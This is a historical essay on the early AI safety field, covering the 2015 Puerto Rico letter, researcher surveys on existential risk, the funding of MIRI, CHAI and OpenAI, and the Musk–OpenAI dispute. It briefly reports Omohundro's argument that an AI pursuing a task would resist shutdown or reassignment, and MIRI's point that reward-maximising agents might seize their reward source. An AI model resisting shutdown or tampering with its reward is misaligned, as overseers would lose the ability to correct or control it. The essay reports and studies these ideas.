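In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought the two sides together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Guests included academics, people from industry laboratories and writers who had been warning about AI for years. The organisers kept reporters out and asked participants not to repeat each other's remarks without permission, so that researchers could speak freely without appearing in alarmist news stories.

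Afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind. Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

The letter was easy to sign because it emphasized AI's benefits and did not mention extinction. The substance was in an accompanying document on research priorities, which covered near-term subjects such as jobs, law and security alongside long-term ones. One passage repeated Omohundro's argument that a system pursuing a task would naturally resist being switched off or given another job. Some listeners had shouted at Omohundro when he presented this argument in 2008. Seven years later it appeared, in flat academic prose, in a document attached to a letter with thousands of signatures.

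Signing the letter showed only that a researcher thought such questions were respectable. Bengio, for example, signed it while playing down the danger in public.

### Sixty-six replies

Krueger had learned early that his concerns were unusual. Over drinks in Montreal, a colleague once asked the group what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and they seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

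*Superintelligence* and the open letter made the worry a topic of discussion in Bengio's research group. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio-Canada to dismiss the fears. He then sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list, along with an article critical of the letter. According to Krueger, Bengio attributed the concerns to people reading too much science fiction.

Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He thought the research priorities document lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He wanted a "radical refocusing" of research but thought political change mattered even more, because competing countries and companies would use powerful AI for its immediate benefits, whatever the long-term risk. He also quoted the passage about switching systems off to show colleagues that the document was darker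 than press reports suggested.

The thread had 66 replies, 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio. People also argued in person, and Krueger best remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks brain size is enough for superintelligence, but Bostrom and Russell had based their case on a machine's abilities and goals.

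Krueger wrote his account in 2026, after campaigning on the issue for a decade, and he is hard on his opponents. The counts and his own emails are its most reliable parts. They also show that the subject wasn't taboo in one of the world's leading deep learning groups in 2015, since a student could argue about it at length with his supervisor in front of everybody.

By 2016, a leading machine learning conference had held its first workshop on AI safety, and researchers at Google and OpenAI had helped write a widely read paper on safety problems. Krueger noticed that strangers at conferences no longer mocked him when he said he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They said that sounded cool and described their own work on computer vision or something similar. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and politely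 changing the subject to avoid hearing more.

Bengio had softened too. Krueger summarises his new position as accepting that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it, while holding that there were more pressing problems. (He changed his mind much more thoroughly later.)

### Etzioni's poll

Some AI researchers objected openly. Bostrom's presence as a speaker at AAAI's 2016 conference in Phoenix was unusually controversial. That autumn Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline stating that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

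His evidence was a poll that AAAI had sent in March to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the details. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
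| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together, which makes 92.5%, and described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. As another reason for doubt, he told Inverse that 8,000 teams had competed for a $50,000 prize to build a program that could pass a New York science test for eighth-graders, who are about 13. None scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. The result was striking, but it was a poor guide to the next 25 years. In 2019 Etzioni's own institute announced a program that answered more than 90% of such questions correctly.

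Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main complaint was that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. He had not asked the fellows whether they considered AI a threat. Russell was a respondent himself and had ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's method counted him as someone who saw no danger. Bostrom also thought that the usual expert forecasts gave too little weight to late dates.

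Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's survey figures would equally support a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They argued that, by his reasoning, people should also ignore climate change. They recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

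Etzioni replied briefly and graciously. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said the rest would become clear with time.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. The answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000, and people who choose it may be calm or terrified. But their own evidence was weak. They relied on a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

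### Asilomar, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The participants went through a long list of draft principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Some concern research funding and the law. One is that highly autonomous systems should have goals that match human values, and another is that systems that can improve themselves should be under strict controls.

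In 2009, members of the AAAI panel had wanted to explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The 2017 list calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and its supporters included LeCun and Bengio as well as Russell and Hassabis. The wording helps to explain how they could all agree. The planning should be in proportion to the expected impact, so someone who thinks the risk is close to zero can endorse the principle while doing very little. Another principle states that there is no consensus on how capable AI might become. The principles were not binding, and the institute had chosen whom to invite, but they show that prominent researchers could now safely endorse the subject in public.

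### What the surveys found

In 2015 Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed respected researchers who were on record as taking the risk seriously, which disproved the claim that only outsiders cared. But the list included people who merely thought the matter worth studying, and a list of supporters can't show how many others disagree. Finding that out required surveying a sample of researchers.

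In 1973, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie had already reported on a poll of 67 computer scientists that included a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

The modern series of surveys begins with *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave even odds of such a machine by 2040, and respondents on average assigned an 18% probability to an "extremely bad" result, meaning an existential catastrophe.

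Two-thirds of those replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI that the surveyors had organised or hosted. The average probability of catastrophe was 24% in the AGI group, 8% among the most-cited researchers and 6% in a Greek professional association. The figures for technical researchers are therefore better evidence about the profession than the overall average, though they come from only 55 replies.

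Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a better sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveying everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, which made it harder for people with strong opinions to select themselves. Respondents completed the survey in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

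Taken together, the surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and the chance of an extremely good one at 20%. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

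Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument. Seventy percent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% ranked it among the most important in the field. Sixty-three percent said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8% said it was more valuable. These answers suggest that the strangers Krueger met at conferences had typical views.

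Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when they added four publication venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Survey | Replies | Even odds of machines matching or beating people | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more safety research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012–13, all groups | 170 | 2040 | 18% (mean) | – |
| 2012–13, most-cited researchers | 29 | 2050 | 8% (mean) | – |
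| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (median) | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% (median) | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% (median), 9% (mean) | 70% |

The dates from 2012–13 aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because doing most professions as well as a typical person is an easier target than doing every task better than people. The later three surveys used nearly identical questions. Between 2016 and 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI produced AlphaZero, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Agent57, and the expected date moved by one year. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved by 13 years. Any effect of the game results on how soon the profession as a whole expected human-level AI is too small to see in these surveys.

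It wasn't because the respondents had foreseen those successes. In 2016 they expected a program to outscore professional testers on every Atari game in about nine years, and Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the usual 57 games in four. Some may have considered success at games separate from general ability, as Robin Hanson did with AlphaGo Zero.

Surveyed researchers' support for safety research grew between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Their estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise, so growing alarm is a poor explanation. Perhaps they had seen more examples of what such research involves, or had more colleagues who did it. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about AI's future risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding AI research.

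### How the wording moved the answers

Each number depends heavily on the question. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The forecasts were 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations, though they should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. People in the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have reminded them how much a job involves, but nobody has established the reason. The gap was still about 70 years in 2023.

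Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year ("When will the chance reach 50%?") or a probability ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). A consistent forecaster would give the same forecast either way. In 2023, respondents who were asked for years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who were asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Other respondents, selected at random, gave a median 10% chance that this would happen specifically because humans were unable to control AI. The higher second figure is strange, because one way for a disaster to happen can't be more likely than the disaster itself. Describing a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

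The choice of average can also triple the reported figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the general extinction question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Who is in the sample matters a great deal too. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% on a similar question before it began.

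Critics of the 2023 survey questioned whether its respondents represented the field. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had also ignored her own invitation, as had most of the roughly 20,000 people invited. The best reply to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as respondents overall. It is therefore unlikely that the most worried respondents produced the figure, although this doesn't show whether 5% is a good estimate.

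Answers to a newer poll also varied by group. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, three groups estimated in spring 2026 when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, expected it by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037.

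In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported the most recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The results are hard to compare because the 2023 question was about optimism instead of policy and did not offer "stop" as an answer, though opinion may well have shifted a long way in three years.

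## Who founded and paid for the first safety groups?

Most AI researchers preferred to leave safety work to others, so the field needed donors who would pay people to do it. The Singularity Institute's annual income in 2011 was at most $700,000. In 2017 a single donor gave OpenAI $30 million. Most of the money came from a few people who had made fortunes in technology, and the largest sums went to laboratories that were trying to build advanced AI.

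### DeepMind and its ethics board

Two of the Singularity Institute's supporters, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also invested in DeepMind. Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million the young company raised, according to the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*. Tallinn was afraid of what advanced AI might do, whereas Thiel said at the 2009 Singularity Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity, the moment when machines overtake people and technology races ahead, would take too long to arrive.

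Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, a month after the first Atari paper. The early investors earned a 5,000% return, or about £70 million on Thiel's stake.

As part of its purchase of DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press for one, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Google did not publish the names of the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board ever restrained anyone.

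DeepMind's safety team, which Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna joined, is better documented. In December 2017, Fortune (2017) described DeepMind tests meant to find out how to turn off a system that becomes dangerous, prevent harmful side effects, and make sure that agents cope when conditions differ from their training. DeepMind also worked with OpenAI that year on a new training method, although the two laboratories were competing for staff.

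Google could easily afford DeepMind's costs. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work, estimated in a 2018 email that DeepMind's operating expenses were around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing power. The independent safety groups had far less to spend.

### Cambridge, Boston and Musk's ten million dollars

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of Tallinn's conversations with Huw Price. The two founded it at Cambridge in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees, to study several possible causes of catastrophe, including AI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, became one of its advisers. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research, and CSER (2015) welcomed the gift, although another body would distribute it.

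Musk gave the $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna, Tallinn, Max Tegmark and others had founded in the Boston area in 2014. The institute had just held its Puerto Rico conference and published an open letter signed by AI researchers. Musk said the letter had persuaded him to give. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

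Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 of them to share roughly $7 million over up to three years. DeepMind spent about that much every ten days in 2016. The institute kept the other $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising.

Musk contributed $6 million to the first round. Open Philanthropy contributed the remaining $1,186,000 because it thought the institute would otherwise have to reject good proposals. Open Philanthropy was a funder that GiveWell had created with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It called the competition the first that explicitly set out to fund mainstream academic work on the subject.

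Open Philanthropy's contribution also made room for shorter projects. Musk had required the institute to spend exactly $2 million in each of three years, but a one-year project used some of the first year's money and none of the later years' money. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

Three of the 37 projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, aimed to have machines learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, would study how a learning system could detect situations its designers hadn't foreseen. Others would study autonomous weapons or AI's effects on the economy. A joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy received the largest grant, $1.5 million according to Engadget's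 *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

AI Impacts received a much smaller grant of $49,310, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford gave it another $8,700. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the two grants would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website.

Open Philanthropy judged that deep learning, the method behind DQN and the kind of system that had startled Stuart Russell, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners of this first large round of safety grants. The organisers had told finalists that proposals below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and they limited universities' overheads to 15% of a grant. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew before the final round, possibly because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork.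 DQN had appeared in *Nature* only that February, so the competition was perhaps also too early to attract researchers who had become interested in it.

### Open Philanthropy and the universities

Holden Karnofsky, who had told the Singularity Institute in 2011 that experts were ignoring it, became Open Philanthropy's executive director. The organisation made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and was soon the field's most important donor. (It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.)

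Karnofsky still had some of his old doubts about the institute, by then called MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 "despite strong reservations" about its research plans. Open Philanthropy's staff weren't convinced that MIRI's approach was better than other kinds of safety research, and they found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, $3,750,000 over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017).

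Open Philanthropy's staff had fewer doubts about Russell. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, to spend over five years. The funder's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes him as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic that its staff knew of. They hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of AI research, give students somewhere to learn about it, and let people already interested spend more time on it.

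There probably would have been no centre without this grant. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, spread over ten years. He had already committed most of that money, or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a centre without substantial new funding. The new grant averaged $1.1 million a year, but Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on.

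His collaborators included specialists in robotics, psychology and game theory, along with Bart Selman, who had co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009. Among other subjects, they proposed to study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing.

The donors recorded a forecast to check their judgement later. They gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Apparently still satisfied, they renewed the grant in January 2021 with $11,955,246 for another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

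A university could also end a safety group. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and by the institute's account, the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nearly 19 years. This is only the institute's side of the dispute, but if the faculty did ban fundraising, a willing donor could not have saved the institute. Being part of a university made the subject more respectable, but it also made the group depend on people who might not want it there.

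### The emails that led to OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up.

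A month later he added that the aim would be to create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." By November the plan was for a non-profit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

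The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Greg Brockman, a software engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had helped to create AlexNet, ran it from day to day. Musk had insisted on advertising $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others didn't, and eventually gave about $38 million.

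If game-playing systems led to the founding of any institution, it was probably OpenAI. Altman wanted a rival to Google, which owned DeepMind, and DeepMind was famous mainly for its Atari program. His first email came three months after *Nature* published the DQN paper. Sutskever had also co-authored the AlphaGo paper, so he knew firsthand how strong DeepMind's methods were.

The emails from 2015 that have become public don't mention Atari or Go. If a game result had moved the founders to act, one of them would probably have brought it up when they discussed why the world needed another laboratory. Altman's first email doesn't name DeepMind. He said he was worried about who would control the technology, and Google had many other strengths in AI, including its own large research group, Google Brain.

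The following February, Musk told Brockman in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was "obviously making major progress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui less than four weeks earlier, so Musk may have had Go in mind. He was answering a question about salaries, though, and his immediate point was that OpenAI had to pay enough to attract the best people. OpenAI was already ten weeks old, so the email explains why he wanted it to move quickly but doesn't establish why he founded it.

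Musk's later explanation of why OpenAI was founded doesn't involve games either. He sued OpenAI in 2024, and in April 2026 he told a court in Oakland, California, about an argument with the Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk had complained that Page wasn't taking AI's dangers seriously, and Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." Musk dated the argument to 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013, probably before DeepMind's first Atari paper.

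So the games probably contributed indirectly. They helped make DeepMind valuable and its lead visible, which gave Musk and Altman a specific competitor to fear. Their wish to keep advanced AI out of one company's hands would still have made sense if DeepMind had become famous for something else.

### How a video game changed OpenAI

Games had a more direct effect on OpenAI after its founding. In June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a progress report on the laboratory's Dota 2 project, which then covered only one-on-one matches. Each experiment already needed more than 1,000 processor cores, and experiments on the full game would have to be at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two.

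In July he asked for an increase from 600 chips to 5,000 and predicted that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. OpenAI (2024) published these messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a company post about the dispute, and presented the Dota project as the point when the founders discovered how much computing power they would need. Donations seemed unlikely to cover the cost.

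On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at the two-player version of Dota, a game Musk publicly boasted was "vastly more complex" than chess and Go (Fortune, 2017). That night Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was to be a company that could take investors' money.

OpenAI and Musk give opposing accounts of most of that year, but they agree that the Dota project needed more computing power than OpenAI had. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Musk's lawyers told the court that he had phoned Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, to ask for more discounted computing for the project. This point is among the most reliable in the story because neither side gains much by exaggerating it.

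The negotiations failed within six weeks. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded most of the shares, complete control and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to create a structure that could let him become the dictator. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a non-profit. He left the board in February 2018.

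In March 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, set up a company that it controlled. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The company had about 100 employees, who worked on AI's abilities, safety or policy.

The emails also contain some evidence that a game-playing system changed researchers' expectations. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and OpenAI, reported on a conversation with Altman. She wrote that the Dota program had improved so sharply that people at OpenAI were apparently worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Zilis heard this second-hand and didn't say how many people were worried, but she wrote it down at the time, unlike the interviewees who recalled their reactions years later. Brockman had been more optimistic in January, when he wrote that Dota and AlphaGo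 confirmed self-play as a credible path and that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

### What the trial settled

Musk and OpenAI's leaders each had reasons to tell the story their own way. Musk's case depended on the claim that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity meant to benefit humanity into a business. The New York Times' *Elon Musk says he ‘was a fool’ to provide OpenAI’s early funding* reports that he told the jury he had given $38 million of "essentially free funding" to what became an $800 billion company. Altman testified that he had not betrayed the mission and that Musk had wanted control (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" and pointed out that Musk now ran a competitor, xAI.

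On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, and that Musk intends to appeal. The verdict therefore does not settle which of the two histories is right. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers didn't yet know they would be enemies, but the public has seen only the emails that one side or the other chose to release.

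### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy made its largest early AI grant to OpenAI, which had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it wished. In return, its head, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained in unusual detail why it funded OpenAI. Its staff thought that AI might transform the world within 20 years and, if it did, expected OpenAI to have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. They also thought that safety research would gain prestige, and its researchers better careers, if a leading laboratory did it. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be aiming for such AI while also employing top researchers and advancing the science.

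Open Philanthropy acknowledged an early disagreement with OpenAI, which had begun by emphasizing that everyone should have access to AI, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might become important to keep some discoveries secret. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

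The table lists the main gifts to safety groups and to OpenAI described so far, using the donors' own figures.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 2015 | Musk, with Open Philanthropy | 37 projects chosen by the Future of Life Institute | about $7 million | up to 3 years |
| From 2015 | Musk | OpenAI | about $38 million | first years |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 | – |
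| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | 3 years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 years |

OpenAI received about $68 million of the roughly $97 million in the table, but in 2017 most of its work was on making AI more capable. Any total for early spending on "AI safety" therefore depends on how much of OpenAI's money is counted.

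### Did the safety-minded laboratories speed up the race?

In January 2016, soon after OpenAI was founded, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and progress becomes very sudden, openness could help someone careless build the unsafe one first. Sutskever replied privately that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that sharing the science was useful for the time being because it attracted recruits.

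The wider complaint is that a second well-funded laboratory turned one company's project into a race, and Musk now agrees. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI*, he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Amodei and other OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic, which Musk considered the current leader. He said these events had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". Since every option seemed to lead to acceleration, he said, he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

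Musk had been fighting OpenAI in court two months earlier, so he had reason to speak badly of what it became. But he was also saying that his own decision had led to the opposite of what he wanted, which people seldom do for advantage. His worry is harder to reconcile with his conduct. Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues report in *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* that when his lawyers tried to introduce evidence about human extinction, the judge called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite these risks.

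The release of ChatGPT is the best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders feared a reckless race, hurried each other and then Google. OpenAI released it hastily in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar, according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Until then AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby concludes that once the public had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told him, "This is wartime."

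The main reply, given in Altman's first email, is that somebody was going to build AI anyway. If so, the founders could change only who built it and how much its builders cared about safety. The reply's weakness is that the complaint is about when AI would arrive, not whether it would. A few more years would have been valuable to people who thought they needed decades of safety research. Karnofsky has accepted that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. He and his colleagues had hoped that their influence over a leading laboratory would be worth more than the time lost.

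In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, participants argued over whether the $30 million grant mattered. One, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier and turned to investors before 2019. He believed Karnofsky had got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, but conceded that such influence is hard to prove.

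Another participant compared the research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw. Each draw had a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stood for a model impressive enough to attract serious investors. A laboratory with no other money would have a 26% chance of success from 30 draws. But if it could already afford 300 draws, 30 more would raise its chance only from 95% to 96%. The effect of the grant therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. Its first backers had advertised up to $1 billion in funding, but Musk, the best known of them, was about to stop paying.

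Showing that the grant made no difference wouldn't answer Musk's point, which is about the decision to found OpenAI at all. Google had the money and the researchers to develop advanced AI alone, so the work would have continued without OpenAI. But Google would have had less reason to hurry, and the events around ChatGPT suggest that competition mattered a great deal once there was a product to sell. OpenAI probably shortened the time available for safety research, though nobody can measure by how much. It also paid for some of that research, including the joint work with DeepMind on learning from human preferences.

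## What research problems did the new field set itself?

The donors funded research with no settled methods, and the groups they supported disagreed about where to start. MIRI looked for a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley designed agents that are unsure what people want. Six machine learning researchers, half of them at Google Brain, studied how the learning systems of the time could cause accidents.

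### MIRI's search for foundations

MIRI published its research programme in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) lists six supporting papers, on subjects including decision theory, logical uncertainty, and corrigibility. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why MIRI wanted theory to come before practice.

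Soares and Fallenstein thought that even extensive testing could not establish that a machine more intelligent than its designers was safe, and that the designers would also need to understand why it should work. They based this partly on a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a machine more intelligent than its designers to find much stranger solutions.

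MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a chess move doesn't follow necessarily from the position, the way each step in a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that traces every possible continuation to its end and works backwards. No computer can do this for a whole game, but programmers who know the ideal can explain why a practical shortcut should work. MIRI wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general.

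Soares and Fallenstein considered Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for intelligence a preliminary answer with a serious fault. The formula scores an agent by the reward it observes, so the highest-scoring agents would probably be those that seize control of whatever supplies the reward. It also treats the agent as separate from its surroundings, whereas a real computer is part of the world it acts on.

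Some of MIRI's other problems look remote from safety. For example, MIRI wanted rules for assigning probabilities when someone knows exactly how a system works but can't work out what it will do. Suppose a box contains an elaborate contraption that drops a ball from one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how the contraption works also knows which chute the ball will come out of. But a person with complete plans might still be unable to work it out, and a program that has to predict what another piece of software will do is in the same position.

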